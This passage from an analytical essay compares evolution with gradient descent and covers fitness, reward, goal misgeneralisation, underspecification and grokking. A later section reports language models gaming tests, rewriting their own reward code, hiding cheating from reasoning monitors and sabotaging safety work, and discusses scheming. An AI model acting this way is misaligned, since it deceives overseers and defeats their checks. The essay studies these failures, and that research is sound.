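An infinite N is a demanding assumption. In two dimensions, a quarter of random directions lie within 45 degrees of the steepest one. In 100 dimensions the share is less than one in a quadrillion, and real networks have far more parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that an infinite population is not necessary in practice, because a mutation in a mediocre direction can still lower the loss a little. They used such algorithms on a standard handwritten-digit recognition task. But a mutation that lowers the loss a little is still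 a different step from the one gradient descent would have taken.

### How equivalent is "equivalent"?

A simpler argument for the equivalence, familiar from debates about AI risk, involves only two competing organisms. A parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant. Only one survives to reproduce, and it is more likely to be the fitter one. If fitness is a fixed, smooth function of a continuous genome, and tiny mutations are equally likely in every direction, the average step points up the fitness gradient. Defenders of the argument therefore describe natural selection as a form of stochastic gradient descent.

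The best objection is that the noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the data, so it can be correlated across parameters. Suppose some training examples push two parameters up together and others push both down together, with the pushes averaging to zero. A minibatch will then move both parameters in the same direction, whereas random mutations would move them independently. The step sizes differ too. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on the gradient. In the two-organism model, the step depends on how the chance of survival varies with the difference in fitness.

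Defenders of the equivalence answer that engineers routinely use optimisers with different step sizes, including Adam, and still regard them as gradient methods. They add that a more detailed model, in which organisms face a random sample of environments, could also produce correlated steps. Both points are fair, but if these differences don't count, then nearly every method that compares nearby points is equivalent to gradient descent, because at a small scale a smooth surface has only one special direction, that of the gradient.

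The argument is sound for the average direction of a small step, but calling the two processes "equivalent" is too strong. The noise and the step sizes may well determine which of several equally good solutions a learner ends up with.

Another difference Arthur raises is that gradient steps are not random variation. He still classes both processes as "cumulative selection", in which a system varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before. He compares training to selective breeding, where people also bias the variation. The comparison is loose, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while an engineer calculates the direction of each step in advance.

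### Selection in large populations

A large population can contain many variants at once, and selection acts on all of them. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, studied an infinite population with a finite number of types and no mutation. If p_i is the share of type i, f_i its growth rate, and F the average growth rate, then

dp_i/dt = p_i(f_i − F)

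They show that this is ascent along the "natural gradient". This gradient measures distance by how much the probabilities change, rather than by how far the parameters move as an ordinary gradient does.

The toy policy that answers correctly with probability p shows why this matters. Its parameter θ is ln(p/(1 − p)), and policy-gradient training raises θ at an average rate of p(1 − p). In a population where a share p grows at rate 1 and the rest at rate 0, p rises at rate p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant rate of 1. Both processes increase the same function, since the average reward and the average growth rate are both p. But when p is 0.01, the policy's θ barely moves, while selection still raises θ at rate 1. If we match their speeds at p = 0.5, the policy takes about six times as long as the population to get from 1% to 99%.

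For a trait that follows a bell curve, Otwinowski and LaMont recover a continuous-time version of Lande's equation and connect it to Newton's method. Suppose the growth rate is −(x − 1)²/2, so that the best trait value is 1, and the population starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After time t, the mean is t/(t + 1) and the variance is 1/(t + 1). At t = 1 both are 0.5, and at t = 9 they are 0.9 and 0.1. Newton's method would reach 1 in one step, while selection approaches it gradually with a shrinking step size, much as engineers often reduce the learning rate during training.

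Real populations are finite, so chance also changes them, which biologists call genetic drift. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, asks what kind of noise an optimiser would need in order to simulate evolution faithfully. His population reproduces asexually, and its mutations are blind and have a fixed variance μ² in every direction. He divides it into lineages and follows one of them. Selection moves the lineage's average by its variance times the fitness slope, as in the Price equation, and drift adds random noise with variance

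W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

to leading order. V and V′ are the variances of the tracked group before and after the step, and I is the identity matrix, which here means that mutation is equally strong in all directions.

The formula accounts for the variance that mutation adds to the whole population in each generation. This variance must appear either within the tracked group or as random differences between groups. With one trait and μ² = 0.01, the noise must have a variance of 0.01 if the group's variance stays the same, 0.02 if we narrow the group so that its variance falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and zero if its variance grows from 0.05 to 0.06.

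Once an engineer adds this noise, stochastic gradient descent and several approximations to Newton's method become valid simulations of an evolving asexual lineage. Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. Grimmer criticises Whitelam and colleagues for borrowing their noise and their acceptance rule from physics, and Frank for adding ξ at the end without deriving it from drift. These criticisms seem right if the aim is to simulate evolution, but they matter much less to an engineer who only wants a lower loss.

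Grimmer also describes a maze that a population can escape but plain gradient descent cannot. The corridors all have the same fitness, the walls are lethal, and fitness is higher beyond the exit. In the middle of a corridor the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stays where it is. A large population spreads along the corridors by mutation, loses the mutants that hit the walls, and eventually reaches the exit.

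### Do these results make fitness stable?

None of these results proves that fitness stays fixed. Some of them assume it, and others do without it.

| Result | Assumption about loss or fitness |
|---|---|
| Whitelam and colleagues | A fixed function of the parameters |
| Kucharavy and colleagues | The same minibatch loss for every candidate within a step |
| Otwinowski and LaMont | Independent of time and of how common each type is |
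| Grimmer | May change between generations, but not with how common each type is |
| Frank | No restriction |

Grimmer allows each generation to face a different fitness function, as when birds hatch in a desert, a swamp or a city and meet different predators in each. His derivation still works, so a population can take a proper gradient step in every generation even if the fitness function changes each time.

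The gradient formula can fail when fitness depends on how common each type is, as it does for the cooperators and defectors. The Price equation correctly gives a fall in cooperation from 90% to 84% in the first generation. The gradient formula multiplies the variance by the slope of ln W̄, and because mean fitness is higher when there are more cooperators, it wrongly predicts a rise to 94%. The Price equation gives the right answer because w is the reproductive success each type actually had. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict whether that success will follow the same pattern in the next generation.

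### Is a new environment like a new minibatch?

One reply to Sotala's example of fur in a warming climate is that evolution has a fixed loss formula, which is differential reproduction, and that environments are its training data. A cold winter or a sooty decade would then be a minibatch. Different minibatches give different gradients in ordinary training too, and nobody takes this to mean that the training objective keeps changing.

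The comparison works if environments change quickly and at random. *Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Continuous Time* (Latz, 2020) studies a learner that follows the gradient on one part of the data for a short random time, then switches to another part chosen at random. The learning rate sets the average time between switches. Latz proved that as the learning rate goes to zero, the learner's path converges to that of gradient descent on the average of all the parts, provided their losses are smooth. *A Continuous-time Stochastic Gradient Descent Method for Continuous Data* (2021) extends this result from a finite list of parts to a continuous range of data.

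Latz illustrates the result with two losses, (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2, which are half the losses in the earlier example of forgetting. Their average is lowest at 0. If the two losses alternate at regular intervals of length T, the learner settles into a swing between −tanh(T/2) and tanh(T/2), which is wider when the losses change more slowly.

| Time in each environment | Range of θ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
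| 1 | −0.46 to 0.46 |
| 5 | −0.99 to 0.99 |

If the two environments alternate much faster than the learner can adapt to either, it stays near the best compromise between them. But if each lasts much longer than the learner needs to adapt, it adapts almost completely to one, then loses that adaptation as it adapts to the other.

By this standard, soot does not count as the equivalent of a minibatch, because it lasted long enough for dark moths to take over almost completely in Manchester. A run of wet and dry weeks within one summer is a much better candidate.

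Training data can also change too slowly to average out. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their models on one language after another, each language was a separate environment. Their constant mixture of languages is much closer to the random sampling in Latz's theorem.

Change in one direction weakens the comparison further. Suppose the best value of θ rises steadily by 0.1 per unit of time, as it might in a climate that keeps warming, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and that value. A learner that follows the gradient at rate 1 eventually trails the best value by 0.1. If it learns ten times more slowly, it trails by 1. Smaller steps therefore leave the learner further behind, whereas under random sampling they bring it closer to the average objective.

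Even when the environment changes quickly and at random, selection does not maximise a lineage's average fitness. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so selection favours the highest average log fitness instead. If good and bad years are equally common, a type with a fitness of 2 in good years and 0.4 in bad ones has an average fitness of 1.2. But a good year and a bad year together multiply its numbers by 0.8, so a type with a fitness of 1 every year will overtake it.

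The two processes also differ in that minibatches are drawn without regard to θ, while a population often changes its own environment, as the bacteria in Lenski's flasks did. Latz compares his learner to microbes in randomly changing surroundings, which keep several forms in reserve so that some will suit whatever comes next, but he notes that the microbes have, in general, no obvious equivalent of the learner's optimisation problem. The equations for the numbers of each form are probably not the gradient of any single function.

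## Does selection have a target, or only a strength?

If the changes in a population need not follow the gradient of any single function, it is hard to say what evolution optimises. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala answers that evolution optimises for particular traits, whichever ones happen to help at the time. His argument about AI has three premises:

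1. Evolution selects for different traits at different times, so it has no single target.
2. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not what selection is for.
3. Developers who train an AI system to do something keep their criterion constant.

Sotala concludes that a trained system should keep the goals it acquired in training at least as reliably as people have kept the desires they evolved. If so, evolution supports the opposite of the conclusion usually drawn from the example of condoms. He calls this weak evidence, though, and is wary of any reasoning about AI by analogy.

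### Breeding light moths

To show what he means by a measure of strength, Sotala imagines breeding peppered moths because he likes light ones. A single gene has a light allele, B1, and a dark allele, B2, and each moth carries two copies of the gene. He starts with 100 moths and lets all the light ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones breed.

| Alleles | Colour | Moths | Moths that breed |
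|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | Light | 36 | 36 |
| B1B2 | Intermediate | 48 | 36 |
| B2B2 | Dark | 16 | 8 |

Each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm cells, and each cell carries one allele. The population starts with 120 copies of B1 and passes on 5,400, so the fitness of B1 is 5,400/120 = 45. It starts with 80 copies of B2 and passes on 2,600, so the fitness of B2 is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The share of B1 rises from 60% to 67.5%.

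This breeder is optimising for lightness, not for the fitness of moths. The figures 45 and 32.5 measure how much he favours light moths. If he had preferred dark moths and applied the same percentages in reverse, the fitnesses would have been 30 for B1 and 42.5 for B2. Whichever trait a breeder selects for has the higher fitness, so we cannot infer from a high fitness which trait he wanted. Sotala adds that the equations stay the same if birds do the selecting.

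The idea has a precedent in the philosophy of biology. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including Darwinian and inclusive fitness, and argues that under all four, fitness measures the intensity of selection. On this view, biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

### Colour or survival?

The argument is weakest where it moves from selection by a breeder to selection by birds. In the longest exchange under the essay, the commenter leogao accepts the arithmetic but denies that the two cases are alike. A breeder can choose light or dark at random and then arrange the moths' surroundings so that the chosen colour has the higher fitness, whereas in nature the existing surroundings determine which colour does better. Moths became dark where darkness hid them from birds, so "evolution selects for random traits"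 is a poor description of what happened. It would be a good one if they had drifted between light and dark regardless of survival.

If the trees changed colour, the breeder would go on choosing light moths, so lightness is a good name for his target. The wild population would change colour with the trees, so neither lightness nor darkness describes what selection favours in both situations. "Whatever helps a moth survive and reproduce" does describe it and, together with some knowledge of birds and bark, predicts which colour will spread. So leogao seems right that survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any colour is.

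A weaker form of Sotala's premise about fitness still holds. The number 45 is only a measure, and "survive and reproduce" doesn't identify any trait until somebody specifies the conditions. But he has to give up the idea that evolution's targets are set at random.

### Winning at Go and making toxins

leogao also doubts that a changing criterion separates evolution from AI training, since opponents change in self-play too. A Go program might earn rewards early on for a trick that works on weak opponents, and stop earning them once the opponents have learned to defend against it.

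Sotala replies that such a program is still rewarded for winning, and only its tactics change. He says a closer parallel to evolution would reward the program for winning, then for losing once it wins consistently, then for winning again. His example is the cycle of toxin-making, resistant and sensitive bacteria, in which selection favours making the toxin at one stage and works against it at another.

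This reply compares a tactic in one case with an outcome in the other. Making a toxin is a tactic, like playing a particular opening, and both can go from useful to harmful as rivals change. The outcome that counts, whether more territory on the board or more descendants, stays the same. Sotala's contrast therefore holds for a single stage of supervised training but not for self-play. It also doesn't hold for the whole training of a modern language model, because developers change the data and the loss formula from stage to stage.

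Another commenter goes further and asks why Sotala treats the loss function as real but inclusive fitness as a fiction. The commenter says that, viewed closely, the true goal of training is whatever lowers the loss on the current batch, which closely resembles "whatever traits are spreading in the current environment". The parallel is good for a single step. Over many steps, however, random batches average out to one fixed function, while the selection pressures over a century of soot do not.

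### Long fur if cold

A further objection is that selection does have a constant target at the level of traits. In the example of fur in a warming climate, another commenter on Sotala's essay points out that the rule "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur otherwise" was an advantage the entire time. With enough conditions, the rule becomes a complete strategy for reproducing in any surroundings, which selection would always favour.

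But an animal that lives and dies in the cold never uses the second half of the rule, so "always grow long fur" gives it the same coat. If sensing the temperature lowers an animal's fitness by even 1%, the conditional rule's share of the population falls from half to 27% after 100 generations and to 0.7% after 500. Mutations can also damage the unused half without any selection against them. The commenter knows this, and suggests that the disadvantages of complexity explain why neither animals nor AI systems acquire the complete strategy.

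Conditional responses can still evolve. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) used ideas from learning theory to study organisms whose lives are shorter than the time between environmental changes. Each environment selects for its own response, but a general ability to respond well to both environments can build up as a by-product, even while selection acts against it. This works only if the organisms keep some flexibility until the next change. In their account, a population can evolve a general rule that was no use to any single generation, so it is too strong to say that the rule was "favoured all along".

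### Do people still want what they evolved to want?

Sotala's conclusion about AI depends on his account of human desires. He answers the story about condoms by pointing out that sex alone was never enough to leave descendants, because an infant dies unless somebody wants to look after it. He argues that people evolved many desires, some to do with children and others not, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances.

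Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they want fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. Some foragers who lacked contraceptives killed newborns. According to the anthropological survey he draws on, the Ache of Paraguay disposed of about a fifth of their children, and 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. People were therefore limiting the size of their families long before the pill. He also cites a 2022 poll in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

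The commenter gwern thinks infanticide is a terrible comparison for contraception, because by then the mother has already borne the dangers and burdens of pregnancy. Contraception avoids them, which is why it makes such a difference wherever it becomes available. Another reply points out that forager societies did not have the below-replacement birth rates now common in rich countries.

gwern's best example is sperm donation. A man can father hundreds of children this way with less effort than many people put into video games. Nearly every man who reads about it can work out what it would do for his fitness, and hardly any go on to do it. Sotala has an answer, which is that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment and so selection never favoured using them. This explains the behaviour well, but it also concedes that people pursue the things that once led to fitness and ignore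 fitness itself.

One defender of evolution's record argues that human brains produced enormous population growth, and that a few missed opportunities matter little for the species as a whole. A critic replied that the growth could end if technology gave people more options, such as copying their minds into computers and doing without genes. The defender answered that this is a prediction, not historical evidence. That is fair, but this kind of change is what worries people about AI.

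The answer also depends on which organisms one looks at. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled argues that humans are a small part of what evolution has produced, and that bacteria and trees arguably make up much more of life. This is a reasonable objection to claims like "evolution produces creatures that do not care about fitness". It has less force against the use of the analogy in AI safety, because the question there is what happens to creatures that make plans, unlike bacteria and trees.

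*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that these debates tend to merge. The first, that people trade fitness off against other things they value, is hard to deny. The second, more controversial claim is that a future run by an AI system would turn out badly if goodness had the same place in the system's objectives as fitness has in human values. Sotala's evidence does not settle the second claim. He shows that people still care about children, a trait that selection acted on directly and that led to fitness. There is reason for hope if an AI system cares about human values in the way people care about children. If the system instead learns something that merely goes along with human values in training, what it learns is like the desire for sex, which no longer reliably leads to children once people have condoms.

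### A fixed reward and a wrong goal

leogao's main point is that the worry about AI never needed a moving objective. Training gives a system drives that lead to good results in training. In new surroundings the same drives can lead elsewhere, even if the criterion was constant from start to finish. He adds that the more abstract a drive is, the less it specifies about behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are all ancient. For most of history they did nothing to eradicate smallpox, and then within a few generations they produced vaccines and international health agencies.

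Sotala responds by distinguishing a weak version of the evolutionary argument from a strong one. The weak version, which he accepts, is that a system may behave differently in new surroundings, by an unknown amount. The strong version is that we should expect the system's behaviour to become unrecognisable, and he thinks this requires evolution to have had one consistent target that humans then abandoned. On smallpox, he argues that people in the distant past would have easily understood wanting to be rid of a disease. leogao answers that he only ever meant the weak version and considers it sufficient.

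Experiments on goal misgeneralisation support leogao here. A system's goal misgeneralises if the system remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what the training reward was meant to encourage. In the best-known study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner, easily finding its way through unfamiliar mazes.

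The reward did not change during training. If the cheese is always in the corner, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner are equal in every training episode. Both rewards therefore produce the same updates, so longer training could not have taught the mouse which one the researchers intended.

The researchers found similar failures in other games. An agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end ran to the end and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Another agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were plentiful the agent kept collecting more than it could use. The coin failure became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, so a little well-chosen variety in the data can help a lot. But someone first has to notice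 that the coin is always at the end of the level.

Saying that the mouse wants the corner is also too simple. Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a maze-solving network of this type in 2023 and found that it pursued several goals depending on the context. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, and they found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's location. They could partly steer the mouse by altering those parts.

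These results count against Sotala's hope that developers, unlike evolution, can give an AI system one explicit goal from the beginning, because the mouse had a single constant reward throughout and still failed. The results do not show how often a large language model, trained on far more varied data, will fail in the same way.

### Reward as the size of an update

Another commenter applied Sotala's title to reinforcement learning, arguing that reward measures the strength of an update and is not the target. In REINFORCE, the reward multiplies the step that makes a sampled response more likely, so it acts like a learning rate. On this view, one should judge what a system has learned by the actions that training reinforced. The mouse then looks quite consistent, because it ran to the upper right thousands of times in training and kept doing so afterwards.

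Turner had made the case at length in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He asks the reader to imagine a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot can learn this without representing the button in its network. Even if it later works out what the button does, its training has given it no reason to want the button pressed. It might even avoid pressing it, because the resulting updates could make it care less about rubbish.

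Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that most people don't choose to become drug addicts, even though a drug would give them a very strong reward signal, and he expects many artificial learners to be like people in this respect.

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer makes a related point about language. A dog that sits on command gets a biscuit and enjoys it, but a model is given nothing. The training program calculates a number and uses it to change the parameters, and the model need not have any access to that number. Ringer objects to the common story that models will learn to deceive people because deception gets them more reward. Deceptive behaviour could still spread if training reinforces it, but the explanation has to rest on the parameter updates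 rather than on the model wanting reward.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which the same commenter quotes, provides some evidence for this view. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed record of earlier behaviour and does not try actions of its own. On many standard datasets, the resulting policies performed well even when the reward was zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward, so their performance evidently came mostly from the data. But offline methods commonly keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and the paper contrasts them with online methods, which are sensitive to the choice of reward, as in the random-reward experiment by Ettinger and colleagues.

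### What the reward explains anyway

Calling reward a multiplier is accurate for a single update but misleading for a series of them. Take the toy policy that answers correctly with probability p, and let p be 0.2. A correct answer with reward r moves θ by 0.8r, and a wrong answer with reward r moves it by −0.2r, leaving out the learning rate. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average push is p(1 − p), or 0.16. Now add 10 to both rewards. Each update is much larger, and wrong answers now get a strong push of their own, but the average is

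0.2 × 0.8 × 11 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.16

The average update depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and it always raises the expected reward. We can learn a great deal about where training is heading from the reward function as a whole, but little from the size of any one reward.

The same goes for supervised training. Almost every possible setting of a language model's parameters produces gibberish. Training finds one of the rare settings that produce grammatical sentences, and we can't explain why without mentioning that producing grammatical sentences lowers the loss. This explanation holds whether or not the model represents loss in any way.

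Turner argues that when training selects policies with high reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He uses evolution as a counterexample to the inference from "selected for X" to "seeks X". The counterexample seems sound, but some systems might still seek reward for other reasons.

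gwern's objection supplies such a reason. Turner's argument, he says, makes a minor point about model-free learning, in which rewards adjust a policy that need not predict anything. A model-based learner predicts the consequences of its actions and plans accordingly, so it can act on a reward it has never received. Turner later added a note that restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. He also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise its future reward, would seize control of the reward if it could, because its definition tells it to.

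gwern's own example of the sperm bank complicates matters, though. The men who ignore it are model-based planners who can predict the effect on their fitness, and they remain unmoved. Being able to represent a criterion is necessary for pursuing it but clearly not sufficient.

The question has more practical relevance for language models, because they are trained on text about reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins. In his original essay, Turner thought it no more natural for an untrained robot to think "putting rubbish away leads to reward" than "putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue". In 2025 he conceded that he had not understood how pretraining would change this. If a model already has thoughts about its grader, training can reinforce those thoughts whenever they lead to a higher score.

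### Behavioural selection

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model. They picture an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence what it does in particular contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen that pattern. This is consistent with both Turner's point that reward acts on patterns that already exist and his critics' point that patterns which earn more reward tend to prevail.

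A simplified calculation shows how the two fit together. Suppose one pattern aims at doing the task and another aims at the score, and each pattern's influence grows by a factor of e^r per round, where r is its average reward. In 99% of training tasks, both lead to the same action. In the other 1%, cheating can raise the score, and the score-seeking pattern gets 1 point more, so its average advantage is 0.01. If the task pattern starts out 1,000 times as influential, the score-seeking one needs ln 1,000/0.01, or about 690, rounds to become equally influential. If developers remove every opportunity to cheat, the advantage is zero and the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1.

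Several kinds of motivation can do equally well under this sort of selection. A system might seek reward. It might pursue an unrelated long-term aim and behave well in training to keep its influence, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a jumble of drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. We can't use the model to predict which of these will emerge without further assumptions about where training starts and which patterns training finds easily.

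Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* further divides the systems that seek selection itself. Some would seek reward over the whole training episode, and others would seek the return on the current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less. Given a choice between 5 points now and 5.2 points one step later, an episode-seeker would wait. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a return-seeker would take the 5 points, because the later 5.2 would be worth only 4.68 to it.

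A third possibility is a system that seeks influence after deployment. If it expected developers to discard any version they caught cheating, it would avoid cheating even where an episode-seeker would cheat to get reward. These distinctions matter for predicting how a system would respond to oversight, but they come from conceptual analysis, and Redwood Research does not present them as experimental findings.

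### Do language models seek the score?

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported many cases of language models exploiting the way a task was scored. A model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or alter the tests or the timer. The evaluation group METR described this behaviour in several leading models in 2025. When METR asked one of these models whether its users would have wanted this, it answered no, so ignorance of what people wanted does not explain the cheating.

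Cheating alone does not show that a model is pursuing a high score, because the model may be repeating a rewarded trick out of something like habit. Better evidence comes from situations where the old tricks are useless and only a model pursuing a high score would try a new one. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring, the easiest of which rewarded flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never seen in training. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. The rate is tiny, but a habit of flattering people would not lead a model to edit that code.

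A model's written reasoning can help distinguish habit from intention, since models sometimes discuss the tests and how to get round them, but it is not a dependable guide. In a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, and the model learned to cheat without saying so.

An Anthropic experiment from the same year bears most directly on the dispute over reward. Researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging AI safety work. When they repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. Both runs rewarded the same cheating, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference in what the model learned.

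## What a fixed loss leaves undecided

Anthropic's two training runs rewarded the same cheating but produced models that behaved differently in other settings. In supervised training, too, the training loss doesn't fully determine how a model behaves in other settings, because a large network can reach the same loss with an enormous number of different parameter settings.

Many of these settings are the same model written in different ways. If we swap two units in one layer along with their connections, the list of parameters changes but every output stays the same. Rescaling can also leave the outputs unchanged. For example, a model that computes a × b × x gives the same outputs with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. These symmetries are harmless because they don't change the model's output on any possible input.

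Other settings give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both inputs are 1 in every training example, and the correct output is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the weights (1, 0) give 1, (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5, and (0, 1) give 0.

In this example, the starting point alone determines which solution gradient descent reaches, and therefore what the model does with the new input. Both weights get the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and training that starts at (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Researchers call a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others of equal loss an implicit bias. This bias can also come from the optimiser or the architecture.

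### Same score, different model

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

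D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the standard equations predict that infections will peak at 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

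They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

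In another test, 100 language models resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. The researchers measured how closely each model's associations between gender and profession followed American employment statistics. The correlation was 0.26 in one model and 0.51 in another.

These experiments matched models on held-out accuracy, so small differences in loss could have contributed to the results. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) controlled the loss more tightly. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196 for one dataset). They trained models to fill in hidden tokens, then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to recover grammatical categories in the text.

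| Model | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same architecture and 235 million parameters. Adversarial training added an objective designed to make the representations less useful without raising the loss. The lookup table is an idealised model whose representations are the correct probabilities. It had the best possible loss but the worst results on both tasks.

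This proves that bad solutions can have very low loss, but the researchers had to search for them deliberately. Models trained in the ordinary way did much better, and Liu and colleagues found that they kept improving on the grammatical tasks after the loss had stopped falling.

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with realistic language models. It changed the optimiser to favour parameters at which different batches of text produce similar gradients. A model with 3 billion parameters reached a validation loss of 1.602 with this optimiser, against 1.606 with a standard one. Its accuracy was higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (59% against 44%), but lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (29.6% against 32.8%). The average over eight tests was 40.3%, against 37.1% with the standard optimiser.

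The gain is large for such a small difference in loss, but there are reasons for caution. The text came from a private collection, and the optimiser setting the researchers chose also had the highest average accuracy of the four they tried. In their smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy rose by only two points.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the optimiser in *Same Error, Different Function* by training networks with the same starting parameters and order of data for each optimiser. The networks forecast how much American share prices would fluctuate. Their error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of the typical forecast error, but their predictions differed by 5 to 17% of it. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser changed the predictions more than repeating a run with the same optimiser. However, share prices are very noisy, and simple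 linear formulas did as well as the networks, so the data provided unusually little information to guide training.

### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay is the most direct way to choose among solutions of equal loss. At each step, the training program multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below one, regardless of the data. The gradient counteracts this shrinkage for parameters that help lower the loss, while parameters that make no difference to the loss shrink towards zero.

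In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and γ sets the strength of the decay. If the two-weight model starts at (0.6, 0), with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the error in the sum of the weights shrinks by about a fifth at every step, so the model fits its training data within a few dozen steps. The difference between the weights shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. The model's output on the new input therefore first approaches 0.8, then drifts slowly to about 0.5 while the training loss hardly changes.

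A more striking version of this delay is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that small networks could fit their training examples perfectly, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network.

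The task was addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with strong weight decay. It could memorise the training answers or learn a rule that works for all pairs.

The rule it eventually learned uses circles. The network represents each number a as a point at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines the angles for a and b, then gives each candidate answer c a score of

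cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. But with k = 1, the neighbouring wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high. The network in the main experiment combined five frequencies, which widened the gap between the correct answer's score and the wrong answers' scores.

Nanda and colleagues tracked this circuit with two measurements. They removed everything except the five frequencies to see how well the circular rule worked alone, and removed only those frequencies to see how well the network performed without it. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the circular rule, while its ordinary training and test losses stayed roughly flat. Between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, test loss dropped sharply as the memorised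 answers faded and the sum of squared parameters fell steeply.

In grokking, a network first reaches a low training loss by memorising its training data. A general rule can achieve the same loss with smaller parameters, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. The circuit that implements the rule develops gradually, although test performance appears to improve suddenly.

Weight decay had seemed essential for generalisation, because networks without it often failed to generalise after memorising the training data. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Lucas Prieto and colleagues traced this failure partly to rounding errors. A network that already gets every training example right can lower its loss further just by scaling up its logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1. The gradient for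 that example becomes zero and learning stops. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that avoids this rounding, networks generalised without weight decay.

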